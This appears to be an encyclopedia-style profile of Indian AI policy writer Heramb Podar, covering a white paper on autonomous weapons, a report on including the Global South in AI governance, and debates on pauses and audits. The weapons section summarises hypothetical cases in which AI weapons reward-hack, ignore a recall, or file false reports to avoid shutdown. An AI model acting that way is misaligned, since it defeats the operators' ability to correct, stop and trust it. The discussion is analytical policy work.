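# Heramb Podar's AI governance writing and youth field-building in India

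## Heramb Podar's career and affiliations

Heramb Podar is an Indian writer on AI policy who took up the subject as a student at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Roorkee, a public engineering university in northern India. Podar has been a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington organisation that trains people in AI policy, and has represented Encode India, the Indian chapter of an international youth organisation that campaigns on AI. Podar's main public works, from 2024 and 2025, are a white paper on autonomous weapons, a report recommending that rich countries bring poorer ones into AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions through which societies direct AI), and a short argument for working on AI policy outside the US and Europe. Podar has also posted several dozen comments on an online forum.

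Most of the organisations that shape this field are in the US, Britain and a few other rich countries. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a 2020 count by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and The Future Society, a non-profit. The count found 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good in 38 countries and regions, with 58 per cent of them from Europe and North America. Revenue was even more uneven, as North America had less than 8 per cent of the world's people in 2022 but took almost 40 per cent of its AI revenue. The count is old, and the number of initiatives is a crude measure of influence, but it gives some idea of why a student in India who writes for UN delegates and northern governments is unusual.

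Podar's work frequently uses the term "Global South", which means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Podar also uses "Global Majority", sometimes in the same post. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* uses "Global Majority" for much the same regions, but its list also includes Oceania and the Caribbean and omits East Asia.

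The term "Global South" has blurry edges, which matters for some of Podar's claims. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) puts the Global South at 88 per cent of the world's population, a figure that is only possible if it includes China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people and plays a significant part in AI. The young people who signed the report's preface as advocates "from the Global South" include Encode's representative in Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. The report's description of fragile institutions and frequent conflict fits Lebanon, which also has a signatory, far better than it fits Saudi Arabia. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), which addresses this sort of difficulty, sees little use in adopting another label that may carry similar stereotypes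 and suggests that policy writers instead name the specific regions and power structures they mean.

### Education and roles

Most public information about Podar's career comes from two short, undated profiles, at least one of which Podar wrote. The order of Podar's early roles is fairly clear, but most of their dates are not.

The older profile, *Heramb Podar*, is on a Harvard University web address. It describes Podar as a final-year student at IIT Roorkee with an interest in foundation models (large AI models that developers adapt to many uses) and in aligning them with human values. The file name of the profile's photograph includes the date 2 March 2023, so this version is probably no older than that. The profile lists Podar as Co-Executive Director of Policy for the People but gives no start date. The Harvard web address does not make this a Harvard appointment.

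Before that, Podar interned at the Millennium Project, a think tank for futures research. The profile connects the internship with AI standards. It also credits Podar with a book on cryptocurrency policy in India and with helping to lead non-profit organisations that assisted more than 65,000 people across the country during COVID-19. The profile is the only source for both claims, and it gives the 65,000 as a total for the organisations without specifying Podar's contribution.

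The source for the CAIDP fellowship is Podar's own profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Podar gives the title "AI Policy Research Fellow/Student" there and names both CAIDP and IIT Roorkee. Podar also reports studying for a graduate degree, which suggests that this profile is the later of the two.

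CAIDP uses the word "fellow" for several roles, which makes Podar's fellowship hard to pin down. Each year, CAIDP's board designates a small number of CAIDP Fellows from people who have passed its introductory and advanced courses with distinction and have been active in its policy or legal group. Teaching fellows run the courses, and law fellows work in the legal group. The title "AI Policy Research Fellow" matches none of these exactly. CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group* lists that term's coordinators, fellows and team leaders, and everyone who graduated in spring 2024, but not Podar. This does not contradict Podar's profile, because Podar may have taken part in another term or as an ordinary member of the research group, whom the roster leaves out. But the claim rests on Podar's word, and it would be a mistake to read it as the board's CAIDP Fellow designation.

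The dates for Podar's work with Encode are firmer because they come from publications. *The Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2024), which Encode published on 15 October 2024, lists Podar under "Encode Justice India" and the co-author, Alycia Colijn, under the Dutch chapter. In January 2025 Podar signed the Global South report for the Indian chapter, named there as "Encode India", with an IIT Roorkee email address for correspondence. Neither publication gives Podar a title within the chapter or credits Podar with founding it.

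Podar's last dated piece is a forum post from 2 July 2025. Neither profile lists a role that can be dated to the second half of 2025 or to 2026. Podar may well have a newer role, since students tend to change roles, but the public profiles are too old to confirm or rule this out.

In the EA Forum profile, Podar offers conversations about EA in the Global South, advice on getting started in AI governance, and news of AI policy in countries other than the US and the EU. Podar also asks for forecasting discussions, "dumbed down" technical explanations for policy people, and an answer to what anyone should do after auditing an AI model, a question Podar often returns to. This is the self-description of a policy generalist who follows technical work from outside, which is useful context for a white paper whose argument is largely technical.

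### CAIDP and Encode

CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* still lists its founder, Marc Rotenberg, as executive director and Merve Hickok as president. Much of the organisation's work follows an academic calendar. Participants join a research group for a term, and team leaders coordinate their research and writing. Teaching fellows manage the course, which CAIDP calls its AI Policy Clinic. Some graduates return for an advanced course or join the policy group, whose teams in 2024 followed the EU's AI Act, the G7 and G20, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the United Nations. A separate legal group works on American law. CAIDP also publishes *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, an index of national AI policies.

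CAIDP's *Spring 2023 Research Group* lists more than 162 participants from 61 countries for the autumn 2023 programme, with 49 from Asia, 47 from Africa, 35 from Europe, 17 from North America and 14 from Latin America. Nearly three in five came from Africa or Asia, which is close to the reverse of the pattern in the 2020 count of governance initiatives, although CAIDP's leaders work from Washington. For a student at Roorkee, a programme like this is one of the more accessible ways into the field.

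Encode, formerly Encode Justice, is a youth organisation with national chapters. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 while at high school in California. The older name appears in the October 2024 byline and the newer one in the January 2025 Global South report, so the chapters seem to have changed names between those dates. Encode says it aims for a future in which AI can fulfil its potential, and it campaigns on a wide range of issues. In January 2025 it also ran items on a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission against the companion app Replika and on American competition with China over technical standards.

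In June 2023, CAIDP's Hickok, Rotenberg and associate director Christabel Randolph joined Encode's Revanur in a statement on AI and human rights to a US Senate subcommittee. Podar and colleagues cite that statement to support their proposal for human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before it is used. At least one of the report's ideas can therefore be traced to the organisations where Podar trained and volunteered.

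Both have a different starting point from groups concerned mainly with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those groups tend to ask which work would most reduce that risk, which leads them to the most capable models and the few companies that build them. CAIDP starts from human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Many of its staff and volunteers are lawyers and privacy specialists, and they study harms that existing law already recognises, such as surveillance and discrimination. On that approach, a human rights impact assessment makes sense for a welfare system or a police camera, even though neither poses an existential risk.

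Encode is harder to classify. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. The weapons paper it published also draws on the existential-risk community's technical literature. The later version of that paper, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), cites research on AI systems that might resist shutdown or only appear to share their developers' goals. These ideas were developed by people worried about machines far more capable than drones.

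Podar works across this divide and has commented on it. In EA Forum comments, Podar has remarked that draft laws and national strategies rarely mention existential risk, and that few people in wider civil society seem worried about it. In another comment, Podar complains that people in EA collect EA credentials to impress grantmakers, when opportunities outside the movement would let "us" introduce new people to "the concerns we have". Podar writes here as a member of the movement, but most of Podar's affiliations are outside it, which is consistent with the advice.

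### Main works and their reception

The weapons paper is the earliest of the main works. Encode posted it with a companion paper on algorithmic bias, and the February 2025 version followed on a public preprint server. Colijn and Podar wrote it in response to the draft text of a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, so its natural readers are that group's diplomats and their advisers.

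The Global South report names Podar as primary author and lists ten others from Encode chapters in Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan, Kenya, India and the United States. Eight of the eleven authors, one for each Global South country, signed the preface. The report was timed for the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and directs its recommendations at governments of the Global North. Its discussion of autonomous weapons cites the earlier white paper, so the two works are less independent than listing them separately would suggest.

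The third piece, *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* (Podar, 2025), is a post that Podar published alone. It appeared on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, an older forum about reasoning and AI that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety.

| Date | Work | Co-authors | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024; new version February 2025 | White paper on autonomous weapons (Colijn and Podar) | Alycia Colijn | Delegates to the UN expert group |
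| January 2025 | Report on including the Global South (Podar and colleagues) | Ten members of Encode chapters | Governments of the Global North |
| July 2025 | Post on national AI policy and consultations (Podar) | None | Readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong |
| Various, mostly undated | Forum comments and short notes (Podar) | None | People in or entering AI policy, mainly within EA |

The two 2025 pieces drew little notice on the EA Forum, which scores posts by adding up readers' votes, with more weight for established users. Podar announced the report there on 26 January 2025 in a post of the same name, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (2025). A stored copy of that post shows 8 points, and one of the July post shows 1. Since the forum counts an author's own vote from the start, a score of 1 may mean that nobody else had voted.

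These scores date from when someone saved each copy, so they may not include later votes. They also don't measure whether the report got the attention of governments, its main intended audience. Podar has 192 points and 44 comments on the forum in total, so the two posts account for a small part of any standing Podar has there. Podar seems to have been realistic about how little attention such work gets. In one comment, Podar warned people early in their careers against chasing impact, because "hardly anyone will read/care about your shiny new fellowship paper".

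## Podar's positions on autonomous weapons, audits and an AI pause

Podar's most technical work is the white paper on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Colijn and Podar declared equal contributions, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments are Podar's own. The white paper's arguments are about machine learning and would apply to any army, but Podar's later Global South report adds that these weapons threaten poorer countries most.

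### The white paper's argument

Colijn and Podar begin with the main argument for autonomous weapons, that more precise targeting would spare soldiers and civilians. They argue that this precision requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because every kind of machine learning relies on finding patterns or sorting things into classes, they say, a weapon can be precise "if, and only if" it treats potential targets as objects and puts them in categories. But classifiers fail in ways that developers can't fully predict or test for, so Colijn and Podar want regulators to focus on the classification algorithm instead of the weapon's outcomes.

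The "only if" half of this is reasonable, since a weapon that picks its own targets needs some way to tell a tank from a bus. The "if" half is wrong because a weapon can sort targets badly, as the rest of the paper explains. The claim about machine learning is also too broad, since a ship's defensive gun can use fixed rules to identify incoming missiles by speed and course, and most definitions would still count it as autonomous. The white paper therefore covers only some of the weapons under negotiation, though they are the ones whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

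Colijn and Podar list nine risks in a table, each with an assumption they find in the UN draft and their reason for thinking it fails. Their argument relies mostly on opacity, reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and emergent behaviour.

Neural networks are opaque because their output depends on a huge number of learned values, and nobody can simply read a reason off them. Colijn and Podar give no battlefield example, but a drone could destroy a van that its software marked as a military vehicle, and the officer reviewing the strike might be unable to tell whether the software had reacted to a gun mount or a roof rack. Colijn and Podar also use "grokking" for systems that adapt in unforeseen ways. Researchers normally use the word more narrowly, for when a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts, much later in training, to get new examples right as well. Grokking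 in this sense is no reason to expect a weapon to invent tactics in the field.

Opacity would matter less if testing could replace understanding. Colijn and Podar argue that we cannot control or measure what we do not understand, which is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects on patients. Degradation is a better reason not to rely on testing. Test results hold only while the world resembles the test data, and armies change their uniforms during a war. A classifier that nobody retrains will get worse, and the enemy has every reason to speed this up. Degradation seems to me the most solid of the nine risks because it requires no speculation about what an AI system might be trying to do.

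Reward hacking happens when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. In Colijn and Podar's scenario, a weapon meant to reduce the enemy's presence scores higher when it detects less gunfire. It begins to attack anything loud, including construction sites and fireworks.

The concern about reward hacking applies only to a weapon that learns from reward. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Over many rounds, it can find a way to score well without doing the intended task. A target classifier usually learns from labelled images instead. Developers show it a fixed collection of pictures with labels such as "tank" and "bus", and adjust it to reduce the average mismatch between its answers and the labels. The classifier takes no actions that could change the pictures or labels, so it has no comparable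 way to exploit the scoring. Colijn and Podar describe both kinds of learning in their introduction, but their key takeaways list reward hacking among the risks of "classifying algorithms".

A classifier can learn a shortcut. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand on mud, the software may partly learn to recognise mud, and it would still pass tests that use pictures from the same collection. Reward hacking is a similar problem, because in both cases developers have optimised a stand-in for what they care about. Colijn and Podar cite Goodhart's law, which covers both problems and holds that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The remedies differ. Shortcuts call for more varied pictures and tests in new places, while reward hacking calls for a better score or closer monitoring of how the system earns it. Reward hacking itself would become a risk if an army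 used reinforcement learning to steer the weapon or to decide which targets to attack first.

A system with goal misgeneralisation stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Colijn and Podar describe a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. If every column of trucks in its training data had belonged to the enemy, following columns of trucks would have worked as well as following the enemy, and the developers would have had no way to notice the difference. An image classifier can fail in the same way. But the drone Colijn and Podar describe may have made an ordinary recognition error.

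Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody programmed, which appears as a system adapts to its surroundings. The white paper's fullest example is a self-adapting weapon that learns to attack the enemy's supply network and then moves on to civilian bridges and power plants. This requires the weapon to keep learning during the war. An army could prevent it by freezing the software before deployment, but frozen software performs worse as conditions change. Colijn and Podar describe both dangers but don't discuss the trade-off between them.

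Some of the other risks are drawn from research on AI agents that make plans. In one scenario, a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall. In another, a surveillance system reports false sightings to avoid being shut down for underperforming. Both scenarios require a system that can represent its operators' intentions and plan around them. A general-purpose AI agent in charge of a group of drones might do this, though an image classifier does not.

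In a separate forum note, Podar describes a more ordinary danger, that AI will get good enough for people to rely on it too much and stop checking it. This could happen even if the AI does not resist its operators. Podar's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false.

The recommendations are much less detailed than the analysis. Colijn and Podar ask for regulation of the classification algorithm, a re-evaluation of existing oversight, a global consensus and "adaptive oversight mechanisms". They don't specify what a regulator would measure, what error rate would be too high or who would do the checking. They also don't call for a ban, although they write in their closing heading that "we can't reliably control" these weapons. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) made a more definite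 proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Regulators could apply that rule without understanding how a classifier works internally, and it would keep machines from making the hardest judgement, which is whether a particular person is a lawful target.

### The case that autonomy could protect civilians

Colijn and Podar give the opposing case one sentence in their white paper. In another note, Podar complains that a lot of policy research is meant to shape the narrative when it should inform people, and the white paper is open to the same complaint.

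The opposing case deserves more attention. A machine doesn't panic, tire or want revenge. It can hold its fire until the evidence is clearer, because no soldier dies if the enemy shoots first. Russia briefly made this argument in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm, saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The delegate gave no figures, and Russia has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

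The claim could still be true. Colijn and Podar object that nobody can ensure these weapons will work as intended in all scenarios, but nobody can ensure that of soldiers either. A fair comparison would compare the machine's errors with those of soldiers or remote pilots in the same conditions, and neither Russia nor the white paper offers one. Even a machine with a lower average error rate might do more harm overall, because a software fault repeats in every weapon that carries it, whereas human mistakes are more scattered. Armies may also attack more often once attacks are cheap and put none of their own people at risk.

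### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a draft called the rolling text. Colijn and Podar responded to the September 2024 version.

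Later drafts addressed several of the white paper's concerns. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations and to reduce bias in data sets and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement over their own. It also asks them to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning, which would rule out a weapon that teaches itself to attack bridges. Another clause calls for timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. Colijn and Podar warn that a weapon might resist such commands, but a timer on a separate circuit would not depend on the weapon's software. There is no evidence that the white paper led to any of these clauses, and many governments, campaign groups and academics contributed to the drafting.

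The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that legal compliance requires human control and judgement, but blamed Russia and the US, among others, for weakening it. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are nearly the whole subject of the white paper. The December 2025 draft doesn't contain those terms either, so negotiators probably added them during 2026 and then removed them. However, the group's chair told the September meeting that the agreed elements still included a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

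By then 76 states, 70 of them members of the treaty, supported negotiations on binding rules, and seven countries proposed starting them. But the review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, and with no commitment to make it binding. According to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, though the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement".

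The white paper calls for a global consensus, but the consensus rule allowed a few military powers to hold back a majority. Better technical arguments might not have moved governments that want to develop autonomous weapons without restrictions.

### Objections to a pause in AI development

Podar's comments on an AI pause are a quick list of reactions to another person's piece. They are undated, but Podar probably wrote them before 2025, because they refer to a "recent" report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, which published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024. Most of the comments are about what would make a pause hard to agree on, maintain or end, though Podar doesn't reject one outright.

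Countries would have to trust one another to keep to a pause, and Podar thought existing verification methods were weak. Podar called the Biden administration's controls on chip exports a step in the right direction and came to see control over computing power as a more effective tool. But Podar thought Washington wanted to curb China's technology rather than pause AI, and that China might respond by treating AI as a race, which would make the trust needed for a pause harder to build.

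The political objections to a pause are about incentives. A politician who paused a popular technology would anger the industry, have little precedent to point to, and need a good reason to show voters, so Podar expected such steps to follow a triggering event. Podar also suspected that proposing a pause could make a party look weak and the technology seem even more important. Podar gave little weight to polls in which Americans supported a pause, because the wording can sway the answers and agreeing is easy.

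Podar also argued that a pause would hurt the countries that stand to gain most from AI, or think they do, and that these tend to be in the Global South. How much they would lose depends on the kind of pause. If only the training of more capable models stopped, clinics and farm advisers could still use existing ones, which might give them most of the benefit. A halt to deployment would do far more harm. Podar doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of pause or estimate the losses from either.

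The best objection concerns how a pause would end. Podar wanted anyone who argues for a pause to state the "resume" conditions, and doubted that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, has a well-defined end point. Without such conditions, a pause could end on an arbitrary date or become a permanent ban. The forum post *Response to coordinated pausing* argues that auditors who asked companies to pause would face legal challenges over both the reasons for the pause and the conditions for ending it. However, Podar may be asking for too much in seeking a definition of acceptable behaviour that all stakeholders share. Governments could let work resume once a model passed specified tests, even if people still disagreed about what an aligned system is.

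OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar on 30 November 2026, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Each limit would work like a pause with a condition for resuming. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Perplexity could help show when a company should stop, but not when it may continue, because it measures ability and not whether the safeguards work. Someone would still have to define "adequate", which is Podar's problem again.

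Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company might, for instance, keep text prediction just short of the limit and add skills by rewarding the model for completing tasks, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. The companies were still debating how to measure the stopping point and had not settled the conditions for going further. The political damage does look smaller than Podar expected, at least when the industry itself makes the proposal.

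### Notes on policy method

Podar's notes on how to influence policy are also mostly undated. One treats the Biden chip controls as current policy, and a reply to another includes a joke about a future "ChatGPT 5", so at least some were written before 2025.

Podar's main advice is to pursue small policy changes first. Podar writes that governments move slowly and incrementally, and might begin with risk monitoring and only later require audits. Large changes usually need a precedent of similar size, and every group that meets a policymaker thinks its own issue is the most pressing. Podar therefore wanted people worried about existential risk to work on present harms too, partly to get a foot in the door and partly to work with organisations that considered existential risk a fringe concern. Answering public consultations was one way to begin. The risk is that advocates never get beyond the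 small steps. Podar seems aware of this, and complains elsewhere that people confuse movement with progress when a bill passes but leaves details such as risk levels open to industry influence.

Podar also recommended appealing to human rights, as a norm that governments already accept, and cited the UN human rights chief's 2021 call for a moratorium on AI systems until adequate safeguards were in place. That call was narrower than Podar's summary, since it applied only to systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. An established norm can help start a discussion, but the weapons talks suggest that states can still keep it out of the text. According to Human Rights Watch, the final expert text narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which leaves out human rights law.

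Podar warned that if safety advocates don't define and answer the technical concerns, "someone else will and safety wash the concerns away". Safety washing means presenting a product or policy as safe without the substance to support the claim. Podar added that civil society groups need to know what they mean by "explainable" and "algorithmic transparency". Podar had also objected that working groups usually write technical specifications only after policymakers have set broad goals, but later retreated from this and wrote that "there is a balance". The original advice to define technical terms would have improved the white paper, in which Colijn and Podar criticise black-box weapons without defining how much explanation would be enough. A manufacturer could therefore meet their concern with almost any explanation.

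### After a failed audit

Podar saw no good answer to what should happen after an audit finds something wrong with an AI model. In a note, Podar blamed poor understanding of how models work inside, which makes it hard to isolate the mechanism behind a fault, and complained that governance papers barely discuss this.

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they may have to apply. Podar expected small steps like this from governments, but the commitments are voluntary, and neither deadline settles what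 a company must do if an auditor finds a serious fault.

Auditors who check a company's internal controls may find that it skipped a required test, and the remedy is to run the test. But Podar was asking about faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to deceive its users, where the remedy is less clear. A company can still act before it finds the mechanism behind such a fault. It can delay the release, restrict who has access, or retrain the model and test it again. An audit scheme needs a list, drawn up in advance, of findings that would trigger such steps, and someone other than the company with the power to insist on them. Auditors hired by the companies are poorly placed to insist, and *Response to coordinated pausing* warns of a race to the bottom as auditors compete for clients.

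## Including the Global South in AI governance

Podar's other two main works, the January 2025 report and the July 2025 post, are about who takes part in AI governance.

### Six reasons for inclusion

Podar and colleagues give northern governments six reasons to include the Global South in AI governance. Companies could exploit the gaps between national rules, and AI risks cross borders. Countries that had no say in an agreement may dismiss it as neo-colonial. Policymakers in the Global South have encountered problems that northern policymakers overlook. Shared standards help everyone, as they do in aviation, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

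Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting gaps between rules to save on compliance. The report cites the waste trade of the 1980s and 1990s as a precedent, when firms in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer countries with weaker environmental laws. Governments eventually responded with the Basel Convention.

The comparison with waste dumping works well for a company that releases a poorly tested product abroad. If nobody in a country makes a lender check its credit-scoring software for bias, the people there bear the harm, as people near a waste dump did. The comparison works less well for a company that moves development abroad to escape rules at home. Waste leaves the exporting country for good, but the company will usually want to sell its AI back in the rich market, where a regulator can demand tests before the sale. Malaysia plans a similar rule, in a law that would cover AI designed,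 developed or used in the country, wherever the hardware is, according to w.media's *Malaysia to enact AI law*. Lesotho, with just over two million people, would find such a rule harder to enforce, because a company could ignore it or leave.

The history of the waste trade offers an argument for inclusion that Podar and colleagues don't mention. The global Basel Convention of 1989 let exporters ship hazardous waste if the importing country consented. Many African governments, whose countries were receiving the waste, thought this too weak. In 1991 they agreed on the Bamako Convention, which bans hazardous waste imports into Africa.

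Podar and colleagues illustrate cross-border risks with the 2008 milk scandal, in which milk and infant formula from China contained melamine, a toxic chemical. They write that the products spread worldwide, affected more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. But nearly all of those children were in China. Importing countries could protect themselves with bans and tests, so the case mainly shows how a weak regulator harms its own citizens. Border checks would be less effective against AI, since people can download a published model and misuse it from anywhere, so in this respect the analogy understates the danger.

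The analogy also applies only to countries that make the product. China makes advanced AI, but most of the Global South imports it. Weak rules in Ghana are unlikely to result in a dangerous model being sold in Germany, though they could allow a fraud ring to operate from Ghana.

Neither case shows that inclusion is necessary, because rich countries could test imports without consulting anyone. The argument for inclusion therefore depends on legitimacy. Podar and colleagues cite the UN's 2018 migration compact, which lost support as governments withdrew. This is a poor example, because the five countries that voted against the compact (the US, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Israel) were all high-income and had all been free to join the negotiations.

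Mobile money is a better example. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that Kenya's M-PESA service lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of the country's total, out of poverty. It also brought opaque pricing and new kinds of fraud. They write that policymakers in such regions developed innovative responses. Northern regulators would most want to know what those responses were, but the paper doesn't describe any.

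### Five objectives

Podar and colleagues set five objectives, with deadlines that presumably run from the report's publication.

| Objective | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes in the Global South | Feasibility study within six months | Plan and funding proposals within one year, groundwork by two years |
| A moratorium on autonomous weapons | Technical workshop within four months | Technical report within one year |
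| AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Working group within three months | Draft guidelines within six months, pilot projects within one year |
| Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Task force within three months | Findings on human rights impact assessments within one year |
| Less language and cultural bias | Work on stress tests begins within three months | Results and recommendations within one year |

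An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI systems and advises on their risks. The feasibility study would identify obstacles to creating such institutes in the Global South. Existing institutes in the North would then adapt their safety protocols to local laws, languages and infrastructure, host visiting researchers, and agree in advance how to send experts and equipment in an AI emergency. This plan is modelled on the Global Health Security Agenda, through which countries help one another prepare for epidemics.

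Podar and colleagues neither name a government to run the study nor estimate its cost. When announcing the report, Podar added "(Regional)" before "AI Safety Institutes". This is a sensible change because testing advanced models takes scarce engineers and a lot of computing power, which neighbouring countries could share.

Some of the other proposals are less convincing. One would have northern regulators look for cultural blind spots by testing their rules on "simulated Global South scenarios", though they could ask regulators in Lagos or Dhaka instead. Podar and colleagues also want AI tools that detect autonomous weapons, modeled on the remote monitoring used for treaties on weapons of mass destruction. This would be hard to do remotely, because a satellite image can show a missile silo but not whether a drone's pilot or its software chose the target.

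The development objective includes a safety and ethics audit before any aid agency deploys an AI project. Podar and colleagues name two such agencies, USAID in the US and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. They cite the Millennium Villages Project as a warning because it encouraged African farmers to plant maize that many then struggled to sell because markets were too far away.

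### What had happened by late 2026

The Paris summit was the report's first chance to have an effect. Podar and colleagues call it the AI Safety Summit, but France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and given safety less emphasis. France and India co-chaired it, and about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The US and Britain, which had the best-known AI safety institutes, refused to sign.

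*AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, points out that summits like this usually end in joint declarations and have no institution behind them. They are therefore a poor way to assign work with a six-month deadline. Podar and colleagues also suggest asking absent governments for feedback after each summit. That would help with the next agenda, but the attending countries would already have agreed on the text.

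The two best-known AI safety institutes changed in 2025, when Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the US reorganised its own as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Podar and colleagues had relied on northern institutes for adapted protocols, emergency plans, audit guidelines and regional maps of weapons risks.

No government seems to have announced the feasibility study, which was due by July 2025. The two-year mark for groundwork is January 2027. Kenya joined an international network of safety institutes in 2024, and India announced its own institute in January 2025, but neither was following the report's plan.

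The shortage of expertise that the report describes persists. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the Government of Lesotho listed capacity-building as its first priority and said that countries without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI or negotiate global rules from an informed position. The dialogue was open to every UN member, so it is closer to what Podar and colleagues wanted than an invitation-only summit.

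The idea of auditing USAID projects was quickly outdated. President Trump ordered a freeze on US foreign aid on 20 January 2025, six days before Podar announced the report, and USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July. An audit rule might have covered little anyway, because the agency's foreign assistance programmes had only two AI systems in use in May 2023, according to Podar and colleagues. The loss of ordinary aid did far more damage. In Lesotho, cuts to HIV and tuberculosis programmes created a healthcare crisis, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Lesotho 2025*.

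In a footnote, Podar and colleagues promise a second report on what Global South governments should do, but it does not seem to have appeared. Without it, Global North governments have no account of what a host country would contribute to an institute or want from it.

### The case for answering consultations

Podar's July 2025 post is closer to that missing subject, though its readers are people in EA and AI safety. Podar had spent six to eight months helping to draft recommendations and official statements for governments and institutions. The post names Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia, Israel and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (the African Union's human rights body). Chile and Israel are high-income countries, so Podar is using "Global Majority" loosely.

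In an earlier forum comment, Podar wanted more people in EA to answer public consultations, in which governments invite comments on a draft law, policy or strategy. Another user agreed, and suspected that such responses had done a lot to make existential risk a normal topic in British policy. The user linked to evidence submitted to parliamentary committees in 2016 and 2017 and to a submission to a review of computing in 2022. These examples show persistence, but people who submit evidence often meet officials and publish research too, so the effect of the submissions is hard to isolate. British committees also publish written evidence and question some of the people who submit it in person, while a small ministry may do neither.

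In the post, Podar argues that national rules are a fallback if larger ones fail, and that few others are doing this work. Podar also expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to one day mediate between the Global North and South, and thinks governments need to judge AI risks in their local setting.

The argument about mediators is the most speculative. Podar's precedents include the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. Developing countries won a rule that lets importers refuse shipments when the science is uncertain, but the US, Canada and Argentina, all big exporters, never became parties. A similar AI treaty might leave out the countries that build the most capable models. South Africa has also struggled with its own AI policy. It opened a draft for comment in 2026 and then withdrew it, according to *Call for comments on and withdrawal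 of the Draft South Africa National...*, which cites a news report that the draft contained made-up research.

### Who made the submissions

Podar probably did most of this work through CAIDP. CAIDP's *Summer 2025 Legal Group* (2025) includes the policy teams for that spring and lists Podar first in the "Global Majority Team", misspelling the name as "Herman Podar". It describes Podar as a policy research group lead who "tracks and writes statements". This is firmer evidence of a CAIDP role than Podar's own forum profile. The team had six other members, including a Kenyan lawyer and the founder of the Tanzania AI Community. A coordinator reviewed the policy group's submissions.

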